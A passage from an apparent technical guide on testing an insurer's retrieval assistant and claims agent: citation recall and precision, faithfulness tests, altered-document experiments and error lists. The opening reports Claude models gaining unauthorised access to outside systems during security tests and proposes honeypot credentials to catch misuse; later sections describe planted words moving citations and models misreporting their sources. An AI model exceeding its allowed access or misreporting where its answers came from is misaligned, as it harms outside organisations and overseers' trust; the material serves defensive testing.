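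A real failure shows why the insurer needs both. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. A network block would have stopped them despite the wrong description. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training, and found no other cases as severe.

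The insurer can run a small version of these tests on a copy of its own system. It could put a fake administrator password in the notes of 200 test claims, make each claim slightly easier to settle with that password, and record every attempt to use it. Even if the agent made no attempts in the 200 claims, that result would be consistent with a true rate of up to 1.5%. The insurer can also put the fake password in the live system as an alarm, since nobody has an honest reason to use it.

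The enforced limits need a different test, one that bypasses the model. A tester calls the tools directly, trying in turn a colleague's claim number, an amount of £5,001, an unverified bank account, an expired token and a fifty-first proposal within the hour. The software should block all five every time. If any attempt succeeds, there is a bug to fix before the agent handles another claim.

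## Checking that cited sources support the answer

The assistant can stay within its limits on data and tools, pick the correct edition and still write a sentence that none of the passages it searched supports. A handler with a customer on the phone has a minute or two to notice the error, so the citation has to be quick to check.

### What a useful citation contains

For the question about the empty house, a good citation might read: "Home policy, 2026 edition, clause 4.2, for policies starting or renewing from 1 January 2026: 'Cover for leaks ends once the home has been unoccupied for 30 days.'" It includes the exact words, the version and the date, and links directly to that clause in the document.

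The link should open the version that the assistant used, because the document may have changed since. It should also go through the system where the document is filed, so that the system checks the reader's permission again. If the handler forwards the answer to someone who may not read the source, the link will not open for that person, but nobody can recall the answer itself.

A link to a whole document is easier to build than a link to a passage, but much slower to use. The insurer's 10,000-token policy wording is about 7,500 words, or half an hour's reading, while a 512-token passage takes about a minute and a half. Few handlers will spend half an hour checking one sentence. But a passage on its own can omit an exception in the next clause, so the link should open the full document with the passage highlighted.

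Ordinary software should write the citation. The model only has to put a passage number after each sentence, and the software fills in the title, edition, quotation and link from the data stored with that passage. If the model writes "7" when it received five passages, the software rejects the number. This rules out invented sources, but the model can still choose the wrong passage.

### Citing while writing or afterwards

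A model can add citations as it writes, or a second step can attach them to a finished draft. *C²-Cite* (2026) notes that the second step requires extra computation. Citing during writing depends on the model following the citation format.

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citing sources while writing an answer with attaching citations afterwards. They tested both approaches on four datasets, mostly with a small Llama model. On FEVER, a set of claims for fact-checking, the best method of citing during writing scored 94% for correctness but included only 27% of the expected citations. Attaching citations afterwards scored 75% and included 74%. On a set of scientific texts, the two approaches scored almost the same. Adding retrieval made a bigger difference than the timing of the citations. Saxena and colleagues recommend attaching citations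 afterwards for most high-stakes work, and citing during writing where precision matters most.

Attaching citations afterwards carries a risk that these scores don't measure. The second step looks for a passage that resembles the sentence, so if the model has wrongly written "60 days", it may well find the 2024 edition and cite it in support of the mistake. This step therefore needs the same date and permission filters as the original search. The insurer could instead let the model cite as it writes, then run a separate check that flags any sentence its citation doesn't support.

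### Citation recall and precision

Citation recall is the share of statements that are fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support the statements they're attached to. Low recall leaves readers with claims they can't verify, and low precision makes them waste time opening irrelevant sources.

Suppose a handler asks, "Will the home policy pay for a hotel while a customer's house is being repaired?" The assistant answers in five statements with six citations (an invented example, like the rest of the insurer's figures):

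| Statement | Citations | Supported? | Useful citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy pays for temporary accommodation if damage makes the home unfit to live in | Policy, clause 12.1 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| It pays up to £15,000 | Policy, clause 12.2; claims manual, page 8, on furniture | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Payments stop after 12 months | Policy, clause 12.3 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| The customer needs the insurer's agreement before booking | Claims manual, page 40 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
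| The insurer pays the hotel directly | Claims manual, page 41, on repairers' invoices | No | 0 of 1 |

$$\text{recall} = \frac{4}{5} = 80\% \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{4}{6} \approx 67\%$$

The scores also depend on how the marker treats partial support. Suppose page 41 had said that the insurer pays *approved* hotels directly. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, count a partly supporting citation towards precision but require full support for recall, which would give 83% precision and leave recall at 80%. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, give half marks for partial support, which would give 75% precision and 90% recall. A supplier's claim of "90% citation recall" is therefore hard to interpret unless the supplier also states the marking rule.

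### A perfect score with an exception missing

Removing the fifth statement and the citation about furniture would raise both scores to 100%, because all four remaining statements have full support and all four remaining citations are useful. But the answer would still omit clause 12.4, under which the insurer pays nothing for accommodation if nobody was living in the home when the damage happened. A handler whose customer had moved out before the damage could promise up to £15,000 that the policy doesn't cover.

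Recall and precision can't detect this or an outdated source, such as the 2024 edition, because they only compare the answer's statements with the cited passages. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) makes the same point about law, where a real citation is enough only if the source has authority for the place, date and type of case.

To find omissions, somebody has to decide what a complete answer contains. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) describes a public test of RAG systems in which the organisers list the facts relevant to each question, mark some as vital and count how many of the vital facts the answer fully states. The insurer's document owners could do this for the 100 most common questions, marking every exception as vital. At 15 minutes a question, that would take 25 hours. The software could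 also fetch the rest of the section whenever it retrieves one clause, so that the model receives clause 12.4 along with 12.1. This makes prompts longer and doesn't guarantee that the model will mention the exception.

### How people and models check support

With six citations per answer, the insurer's assistant would produce 60,000 citations a week. Checking them all at two minutes each would take 2,000 hours, so people can check only a sample, and software has to check the rest.

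Thakur and colleagues compared people with a language model on this task. Trained assessors at the US standards institute NIST and OpenAI's GPT-4o marked whether each sentence had full, partial or no support from its first cited passage. The assessors' marks matched the model's in 56% of cases when they worked from scratch, and in 72% when they could see the model's mark first. Seeing the model's mark may have helped them notice things, or the assessors may have deferred to it.

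GPT-4o was also more lenient than the human assessors. Of 6,742 pairs that people marked from scratch, they found no support in 35%, while GPT-4o found none in 18%. The people weren't necessarily right, because another assessor who re-examined 537 pairs agreed more with GPT-4o than with the original assessors, although agreement was low in both cases. GPT-4o's rankings of whole systems were close to the human rankings, so such a judge may be good enough for choosing between two assistants but unreliable about a single sentence.

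Hwang and colleagues found that more recent judges of research reports were similarly lenient. When experts and the model assessed the same claims, they agreed 69% of the time on recall and 75% on precision.

Entailment models are smaller and cheaper. They estimate whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, the clause "cover ends after 30 days" implies "a leak on day 35 is not covered" and contradicts "cover lasts 60 days". The software first has to split the answer into statements and make each one complete, because "it pays up to £15,000" can't be checked until "it" is replaced with what it refers to.

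### Whether a checker works on other documents

A checker that performs well on one dataset may fail on another. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) tested eight automatic checkers on 1,610 examples from four datasets in which people had marked whether the cited evidence supported the statement. They added a fifth dataset, HAGRID, with 2,150 examples. Of the four checkers shown below, BERTScore compares the meanings of words in the statement and the evidence, and MiniCheck is a model trained to check claims against documents.

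Each score is the chance that a checker rates a randomly chosen supported statement above a randomly chosen unsupported one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect checker scores 1.

| Dataset | Word overlap | BERTScore | Entailment model | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
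| ExpertQA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| HAGRID (long answers) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The entailment model was the best of the eight on short claims but little better than chance on LFQA. Long evidence may be the cause, though the audit couldn't establish this. LFQA's passages run to about 320 words, whereas HAGRID, where the same model came first, uses short quotations as evidence. The HAGRID result also shows that long answers alone don't explain the poor performance on LFQA. The insurer's 512-token passages are slightly longer than LFQA's, which is a reason for caution about this type of checker.

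Ding and colleagues then chose the checker with the highest average score on three of the four main datasets and tested it on the fourth. On average, it scored 0.172 below the best checker for that dataset. Using MiniCheck for every dataset reduced the average gap to 0.044. No checker worked well on ExpertQA.

Claude Opus 4.8, a language model used as a judge, did better in that its scores never fell sharply on any of the four main datasets, ranging from 0.73 to 0.92. But it cost about 100 times as much, could give different results on repeated runs and returned no usable score for 15% of the items. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 separately marked 160 examples, they agreed closely with each other but only moderately with people, so agreement between two AI judges is weak evidence that either is right.

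The audit covered only English texts, and newer judges may do better, but its advice to test the checker on your own documents still seems sound. The insurer could have two people each mark 300 pairs of statements and passages, which would take 20 hours in total at two minutes a pair, and compare several checkers with their marks. It should look at short personnel rules and long policy clauses separately. If a cheap checker does well enough, it can run on every answer, and a language model can recheck the doubtful ones.

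### Tests of professional tools

Legal research companies have sold RAG products for several years, and lawyers have good reason to check the products' citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test, though it is now mostly of historical interest. The researchers put 202 questions to three products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, following a preregistered plan, and reviewed the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim it was cited for. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

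The products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 42%, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. In one answer, Lexis+ AI cited a real case that was still valid but relied on its description of an older ruling that the Supreme Court had overturned. Almost half of the questions concerned changes in the law or differences between courts, or contained false premises, so the products may have hallucinated less often on routine questions.

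The companies have since released successors. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the study did not cover them. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* reports that in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with one of the successors, Westlaw's CoCounsel. This shows that errors still get through, but a single case can't show how often.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* tested newer products in July 2025. Lawyers and law librarians marked answers to about 200 questions without knowing which came from the specialist tools Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, from ChatGPT, or from a group of lawyers working without generative AI. When the AI products gave an answer, they scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT matched the specialist tools. The specialist tools scored six points higher than ChatGPT for the quality of their sources. On the overall score,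 which combined accuracy, sources and presentation, the AI products got 74% to 78% and the lawyers got 69%.

These figures are not comparable with the earlier hallucination rates, because Vals awarded partial marks instead of counting faulty answers. ChatGPT earned some marks by answering from its training data after failing to find a source, which the insurer would treat as a fault. Vendors could withdraw before publication. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* reports that the market leaders were absent, and LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that vLex pulled out. At least one participant is also a Vals customer. The results support the view that good tools can match lawyers on many research questions, but they provide little evidence about the products that were not included.

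*Promise or Precaution* reports a small test of OpenEvidence, a tool that answers clinical questions from published research. Eleven clinicians in six countries produced 80 evaluations. They rated about 88% of the results as completely or almost entirely accurate, but gave lower marks for comprehensiveness (73%) and for argument and evidence (75%). The raters were the study's own authors, and an overall rating can't replace checking each citation.

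A test from August 2026 resembles the insurer's situation more closely, although researchers built the systems themselves. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, combined two search methods with four language models and asked about the GDPR and a French-language civil code. They measured the share of claims that were unsupported or contradicted, and the share of answers with at least one such claim. For keyword search with GPT-5 on the GDPR, only 1.5% of claims were faulty, but 20.1% of answers contained a faulty claim, because the average answer made about 18 claims. If errors were independent, the expected share would be

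$$1 - (1 - 0.015)^{18} \approx 24\%$$

The real figure is slightly lower because some answers contained several errors. A supplier could truthfully advertise either 1.5% or 20.1%, so the insurer should ask which rate is being quoted. Shorter answers would help, as the Stanford results also suggested. LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports that Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis, so they had more chances to be wrong and readers had more to check.

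The worst system, which used a small Llama model, had a faulty claim in 48.3% of its GDPR answers. The better search method depended on the model. Keyword search led to fewer faulty answers than embedding search with GPT-5 (20% against 36%), but more with GPT-4 (31% against 20%). The insurer therefore can't test the search and the model separately and assume that the best of each will work well together. Some of the civil code figures for contradicted claims need caution because they exceed the totals that should include them.

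Citations from newer models still need checking. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-5.1 invented legal citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. The paper also cites a public tracker that has counted 2,203 court cases with AI hallucinations, more than half of them (1,264) from 2026. Growing use of AI and closer scrutiny by judges probably explain part of that increase.

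### When to decline or show a conflict

Telling a model to decline when the passages are insufficient leaves it to judge what counts as sufficient. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave four related models the same instruction to reply "I don't know" in such cases, and the models did so on anywhere from 15% to 52% of questions. The insurer needs more specific rules:

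- **No supporting passage.** The assistant declines, lists the collections it searched and names the person to ask. It must not mention a restricted document, since even the title "Redundancies, Leeds office" would give something away.
- **A missing fact.** If the answer depends on the policy date, the assistant asks for it.
- **A false premise.** A handler might ask how to extend the 60-day limit for a customer who renewed in 2026. The assistant should first say that the limit is 30 days. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) considers the acceptance of a user's mistaken premise the most worrying failure, and probably the most likely.
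- **Partial support.** The assistant gives the four supported statements about hotels and says that it found nothing on who pays the bill.
- **A conflict.** If two current documents disagree, the assistant quotes both with their dates and owners. Where a rule already settles the matter, as the renewal date does for the two policy editions, showing both would only confuse the handler.

A support checker can enforce some of these rules by holding back answers with low scores, but it will also hold back some correct ones. Suppose it catches 140 of the 200 wrong answers each week and blocks 5% of the 9,800 correct ones. Staff would then have to search manually for 490 answers, which would take 49 hours at six minutes each. If one wrong answer in twenty costs £100, as assumed earlier, stopping 140 saves £700, which is probably less than the wages for those hours.

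Showing the answer with a warning and the highlighted passage would take less staff time. If staff spent a minute and a half checking each of the 630 flagged answers, they would need about 16 hours. Some would ignore the warning, so the insurer might still prefer to withhold answers about what a customer is owed. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) favours similar help for human checkers, with software that points out unsupported claims and omissions.

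### The evidence record

When a customer complains in August about advice from May, the insurer has to know what the assistant told the handler and why. Asking the question again won't settle it, because the documents may have changed and the supplier may have retired the model. The software should save a record at the time:

| Item | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| User and time | Handler 2216, 14 May 2026, 10:42 | Finds everyone who received the same bad advice |
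| Question | "Will the home policy pay for a hotel...?" | Shows whether the handler left out an important fact |
| Passages and versions | Five identifiers, each with its edition and date | Traces an error to a document |
| Permission decisions | The user's groups, the access rule and the result for each passage | Shows why the system allowed access |
| Model version | The supplier's exact version and the insurer's standing instructions | Shows whether an update caused the fault |
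| Output | The full answer, its citations and the support score | Preserves what the handler read |

The permission entry shouldn't list every document the user was refused, because that would reveal the titles of confidential files to anyone who read the log. The groups and the rule are enough to reconstruct the decision. Passage identifiers are useful only while the insurer keeps the old versions they refer to.

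Keeping this record reduces employees' privacy. At 10,000 questions a week, the insurer would collect 520,000 records a year, each showing what a named employee wanted to know. Someone may have asked about sick pay during cancer treatment, or how to file a grievance against a manager. If staff think their managers read the log, they may stop asking.

The insurer should therefore tell staff what it keeps, bar line managers from the log and record each time an investigator opens it. It could replace names with codes, store the key to those codes separately and delete ordinary records after 90 days. Complaints about claims can arrive much later, so a handler who relies on an answer to decide a claim should save a copy in the claim file, where the normal rules for customer records apply. The insurer could delete records of personnel questions sooner, but errors in those answers would then be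 harder to trace.

Even a complete record shows only what the model received and wrote. Van Dort and Heuss (2026) explain in *How Do LLMs Cite?* that a source can support a claim even when the model took the claim from its training.

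## Testing whether the answer came from the cited source

Readers tend to assume that a cited source supports the claim and that the model used that source to produce the claim. A support check tests only the first assumption. A citation is faithful if both are true. If the model takes a claim from its training and then attaches a plausible source, this is called post-rationalisation.

Both terms come from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024). In the paper's example, someone asks for the capital of Germany. The model can take "Berlin" from a retrieved document, or it can produce "Berlin" from its training and cite the same document, and the reader sees identical text in both cases.

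Nobody is worse off in that case, and most unfaithful citations at the insurer would also be harmless until a document changes. Suppose the insurer publishes its policy wordings on its website, and the rented model's training data included the 2024 edition. While that edition was current, the model could write "60 days" from its training, cite the right clause and always be correct. Then the 2026 edition cuts the limit to 30 days. The search returns only the new clause, but the model still writes "60 days" and cites the new clause. A date filter, the obvious remedy for the outdated passages discussed earlier, would not fix this error because the search has already excluded the old clause.

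### How a citation can part from the answer

Van Dort and Heuss studied what makes one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, add a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and recorded which copies changed the model's tendency to cite.

Whether the model added a citation depended heavily on matching names. When "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question, the model's internal representation of the word in the question changed, and that change was enough to switch citing on or off. The representation of the answer was not among the parts that most affected citing. In this model, then, the process that adds a citation can run in parallel with the one that produces the answer. The test covered only short factual questions, so longer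 answers may work differently.

### Moving a citation with four words

If a model tends to cite documents whose wording matches its answer, planting that wording in another document should make the model cite it. Wallat and colleagues tested this on Command R+, a large model that its developer had trained for RAG. They copied short phrases from its answers into other documents and asked the same questions again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases if it was chosen at random, and in 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited.

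Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control. Their main version works like this:

1. The model answers a question from five passages, ending each sentence with one citation.
2. Software copies four consecutive words from a cited sentence and adds them to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for it.
3. The model answers the same question again. The passage it first cited is still there, unchanged.
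4. Software finds the matching sentence in the new answer and checks whether it now cites the doctored passage.

In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the television episode.

The citation moved for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on web text. Nobody has established why the result was better on web text. Given this difference, the insurer has good reason not to rely on a rate measured on someone else's documents.

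The control repeats the test without the planted words to measure how often the model would have cited that passage anyway. In the main version, removing the four words restores the original prompt exactly. The researchers also set the model to always give the same answer to the same prompt, so the control rate is zero by design and the planted words account for the whole effect.

The control matters more in another version of the test, in which the researchers planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The answer cited the altered passage somewhere in 79% to 90% of cases. In the control, without the planted words, it did so in 100%, because the researchers had selected passages that the model already cited. Wallat and colleagues reported 55% for a similar condition without a control, so their figure may include citations the model would have given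 anyway.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. If learning to answer correctly also taught a model to cite faithfully, the agents' citations should have moved less often. Their rates ranged from 1.6 points below the original model's to 4.3 points above it. The only statistically clear difference was a 3.0-point increase on web text. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven points or more, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one. The agents normally run their own searches, but here they had to use five fixed passages.

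The moved citations could count as following the prompt. It told the model to answer only from the passages, and after the planting the doctored passage did contain the words. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and did not check by hand how often it applies. A moved citation also doesn't prove that the answer came from training, since the model may have taken it from the Heath Ledger article and then cited the wrong passage. The test does show that a few shared words can lead the model to cite a passage. At the insurer, a team's crib sheet that repeats half a sentence from the policy could be cited instead of the policy.

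### Changing a value in the documents

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether a model's answer came from the retrieved passages, rather than testing the citation. They took a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false number, it had used the passages. If it gave the original, that number could only have come from its training.

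For example, when the passages dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, the model gave the correct year, 1977, but still cited three of the passages. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, the model answered 1967. The iPhone answer is false, but it is the good one for this test because it matches the passages.

Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of decided claims kept the original value. In one family of models, the rate generally rose with size, from 1.2% at 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% at 14 billion. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 15.7%, about twice the rate of a Qwen model of similar size. In the four larger models, at least 89% of the claims that came from training carried a citation, about the same share as claims taken from the passages, so readers can't identify claims from training by looking for missing citations.

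The rate also depends on how far the false value is from the true one:

| Change to the year | Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Qwen, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (used for the main results) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model is arguably right to reject a source that dates a film two centuries too early. The smallest changes most closely resemble the insurer's problem, because a revised claims limit usually looks as plausible as the old one.

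In about a quarter of its cases, the 14-billion-parameter model gave both the false value and the one from its training, and included a warning that the source looked wrong. Such an answer would be useful to a handler.

### Why support checks and detectors fell short

The researchers tested whether low support scores from four entailment models could identify claims that came from training rather than from the passages. The entailment models did no better than chance. For one Qwen model, claims from training received higher average support scores than claims from the passages.

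Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from its training picks a citation that agrees with what it has written. That makes sense for ordinary documents, which usually agree with the training, but it fits their own test less well, because the altered passages contradicted what the model had written. In that test, the entailment models more likely gave too little weight to one wrong number in a passage that otherwise matched.

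The study also compared ten ways of detecting where a claim came from. The best method measured how much the passages changed the model's predictions at the position of the disputed number. If the model already gave "1977" a high probability before it received any passages, the claim was more likely to have come from its training. This method scored about 0.79 on average, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

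But that confidence shows what a model could have answered unaided, not what it used. One Qwen model could produce the right value without any passages for 220 claims, yet it followed the altered passage for 191 of them. Because few claims came from training, most flags were false alarms. Even among the claims the detector scored as most suspicious, no more than 45% came from training.

Whether that is good enough depends on the cost of each mistake. If missing a bad claim costs *c* times as much as a false alarm, flagging is worthwhile only when

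$$\text{share of flags that are right} > \frac{1}{1+c}$$

If a miss and a false alarm count equally, the threshold is 50%, which no model reached. If a miss counts three times as much, the threshold falls to 25%. With that weighting, flagging cut the weighted total of misses and false alarms by 32% for the largest Qwen model, but by less than 8% for each of the others. The researchers also made the task easier by telling the detector which number to examine. When it had to scan every number in an answer, its score on one model fell from 0.76 to 0.67. The detector also needs the model's internal probabilities with and without the passages, which the suppliers of the leading commercial models don't provide.

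Current models are poor at reporting where their answers came from, so asking them is not a reliable substitute for testing, though it would be much simpler. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, gave eleven leading models questions along with a user's suggested answer, then asked again without the suggestion to see whether it had made the difference. When it had, nine of the models reported this in only 1% to 31% of cases. The other two reported it more often, but also attributed their answers to many suggestions that had made no difference. The study tested suggestions from users, so the rates for retrieved passages could differ.

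Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, found that a model doesn't reread the document when someone asks for its source. They had four models answer simple questions, swapped or removed the document, and then asked where the answer had come from. The swap never changed the reply, which depended on internal values left over from producing the answer. Those values may be informative, but the experiment doesn't show that the replies are reliable.

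### Larger models and private facts

The altered-value test has limits. It used openly available models with at most 14 billion parameters and asked about public facts, while the insurer rents a much larger model and asks it about company rules. The edits were also artificial, and the researchers discarded about a fifth of the cases because the answer contained both values or neither.

The most direct test suggests that large commercial models do well, so the rise with size does not seem to continue. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence in front of each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

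Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the contradicting sentence less often when they had already answered from their training. In that case, they followed it about 85% of the time, and about 71% for well-known facts. The insurer's assistant should therefore search before it writes anything, and a handler who doubts an answer may do better to start a new conversation than to argue in the old one. In a smaller test of 100 questions, telling the models to use only the document brought the rate to 100%.

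One clear sentence is an easier test than five long passages that may be only partly relevant. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered mostly from their training when given noisy passages. The evidence is low scores for how well the passages supported the answers, which is weaker evidence than changing a value in the source and asking again.

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, asked models to summarise documents whose main claim either agreed or conflicted with what the models had learned. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported the conflicting claims faithfully 67% of the time, about 32 percentage points less often than the agreeing ones. Larger models generally had larger gaps. But some of the documents contained health misinformation or social prejudice, which developers train models to resist, and many of Claude's failures on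 such topics were open refusals. A model is unlikely to refuse to report an insurance limit. On topics where the models had no firm belief, they were faithful at least 87% of the time when asked directly.

Models should therefore make different errors on private company facts, though this is an inference, as none of these experiments tested it on company documents. A model that wasn't trained on the insurer's redundancy guide has no old notice period to repeat. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) offer some support in *MemoReason*. They replaced the people, companies and dates in 100 Wikipedia extracts with invented ones and put the same questions to nine models. On questions that required reasoning, the models did worse with the invented versions, but their wrong answers were rarely the real-world answers. With private documents, the insurer might see fewer old values from training and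 more ordinary mistakes.

Several things could weaken this protection. Policy wordings are often public, and a model may also have learned industry norms, such as a 60-day limit at several competitors. If the insurer fine-tunes a model on its own manuals, its private rules become part of the training too. Whether a limit changes may also matter. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models are hardest to persuade with a document about facts that change over time or that people dispute. Jeripity Venkata found no separate effect from how often people edited the record of a fact, but most of those facts were stable, such as who directed a film.

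### A test on a copy of the documents

The insurer can measure the rate for its own model by changing values in a copy of its index. The copy must be separate from the live system, or a handler may quote an invented limit to a customer.

The tester picks about 260 questions whose answers contain a figure, such as a limit, a deadline or an excess. The figure must not appear in the question, and the system must first give the correct figure from the unaltered copy. If about a fifth of the results are undecided, as in the published test, roughly 200 will remain.

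**Replacements should be believable.** The tester might change the 30-day limit for empty homes to 45 days. *FIDES* (2026), which built similar test sets, requires a replacement to be of the same type as the original, fall in a plausible range and read naturally in its sentence. The tester should avoid 60 days because the 2024 edition used that limit, so an answer of 60 could have come from either the altered text or the 2024 edition.

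The tester changes every copy of the fact, including those in headings, tables, summaries and any team notes, and numbers written as words, such as "thirty days". The tester then rebuilds the embeddings and clears the saved answers. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the text of each passage but not its title, where a model could still read the true year. Fixing this cut one model's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%.

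The tester asks the question again with the same model, instructions and settings, then sorts the answers. The log must show that the search returned the altered passage, because otherwise the test measures a search failure.

| Figure in the new answer | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| 45 days | The model used the altered clause |
| 30 days | The model kept the old value, or the tester missed a copy |
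| 60 days | The model repeated the 2024 edition from its training, or that edition was still in the search |
| None, several or a different one | Undecided, so a person reads the answer |

If the answer is 30 or 60, the tester should search the five passages for that figure before counting it as an old value from training. Preparing and checking each question might take five minutes, or 22 hours in total.

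Suppose 12 of 200 decided answers keep an old value (an illustrative result). The rate is 6%. The usual 95% range for a small proportion, called the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *p̂* is 0.06, *n* is 200 and *z* is 1.96. This gives about 3.5% to 10%.

The 6% rate applies only to questions where the documents contradict the model's training, not to all live answers. For most questions, the two agree or the training contains nothing relevant. If 300 of the 10,000 weekly questions concerned a figure that had changed since the model's training, a 6% rate would produce about 18 wrong answers a week, with a range of roughly 10 to 30. This estimate assumes that the model responds to real changes as it does to invented ones.

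The insurer can check that assumption with the 50 questions it already has whose answers differ between the 2024 and 2026 editions. With the date filter on, the model receives only the new figures, so any old figure in an answer probably came from training. This requires no editing, but with only 50 questions, even a result with no old figures would be consistent with a rate of up to 6%.

Reporting public policy wordings and private manuals separately also makes sense, because the private manuals should do better if the inference above is right. But splitting the sample widens the ranges. Six old values in 100 answers would give a range of about 3% to 12%.

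If the rate is too high, the easiest remedy is a firmer instruction to use only the supplied passages. The insurer could also remove sample answers from the standing instructions. In the published test, one model's rate was 5.4% with no sample answers and 12.6% with four. After either change, the tester should rerun the questions, and should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

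### Looking for the figure in the cited passage

The altered-document test produces a rate but can't identify individual bad answers in daily use. Ordinary software can catch some of them by checking whether each figure in a sentence appears in the passage the sentence cites. If the assistant writes "60 days" and cites a clause that contains only "30 days", the software holds back the answer or shows a warning.

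For one of the Qwen models, the cited passage contained the stated value for none of the 35 claims that came from training, and for 96.5% of the 373 cited claims that came from the passages. A literal check for the value would have caught all 35 and raised about 13 false alarms, so about 73% of its flags would have been right. The entailment models, given the same passages, did no better than chance. The literal check would have caught every claim from training because the researchers had removed the original value from every passage. After a real change of limit, it would catch every such claim only if the old figure appeared nowhere in the cited passage.

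The check also works for quotations. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) examined difficult errors in legal citations, most of which involved a verbatim quotation. In 92% of the errors that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words did not appear on the cited page, so a plain text search would have caught the error.

Matching figures takes some care. Software that treats "4,000" as two numbers may look for "000", and a search for "1982" will also match "1982-83". The insurer's version should compare amounts together with their units and treat "thirty days" as "30 days". It will still flag correct answers that involve arithmetic, such as "five days over the limit". If 5,000 answers a week contain a figure and the check wrongly flags 3.5% of them, staff will have 175 false alarms to review, taking a little over four hours at a minute and a half each.

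A literal check can't establish that a citation is faithful. If the model writes "30 days" from its training and the clause also says 30, the answer passes, and the problem stays hidden until the clause next changes. An answer based on the 2024 edition also passes, because "60 days" is in the cited clause. If one passage allows 30 days for leaks and 60 for theft, an answer that swaps them passes too, because both figures are in the passage. The check has nothing to examine in a sentence such as "the customer needs the insurer's agreement before booking". To catch these errors, the insurer still needs a support checker or a person who reads the clause.

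## Measuring errors before release and in use

The figure check and the support checker each examine one answer at a time. The insurer also has to know how often the assistant is wrong, first to decide whether to release it and later to notice if it gets worse. Somebody also has to record the cause of each error, because search faults and writing faults need different repairs.

### An error list by cause and by harm

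Six causes cover most of what goes wrong in the insurer's two systems:

| Cause | Example | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant found | The search misses a clause because the heading that names the cover is in another passage | Split or search the documents differently |
| Wrong passage | The search returns the 2024 edition for a 2026 customer | Correct the dates and filters |
| Misreading | The clause allows 30 days for leaks and 60 for theft, and the answer swaps them | Send fewer passages, or use a better model |
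| Unsupported addition | The answer says that the insurer pays hotels directly, which no passage states | Tighten the instructions and check support |
| Wrong tool call | The agent enters £42,000 instead of £4,200 | Set limits in the payment software |
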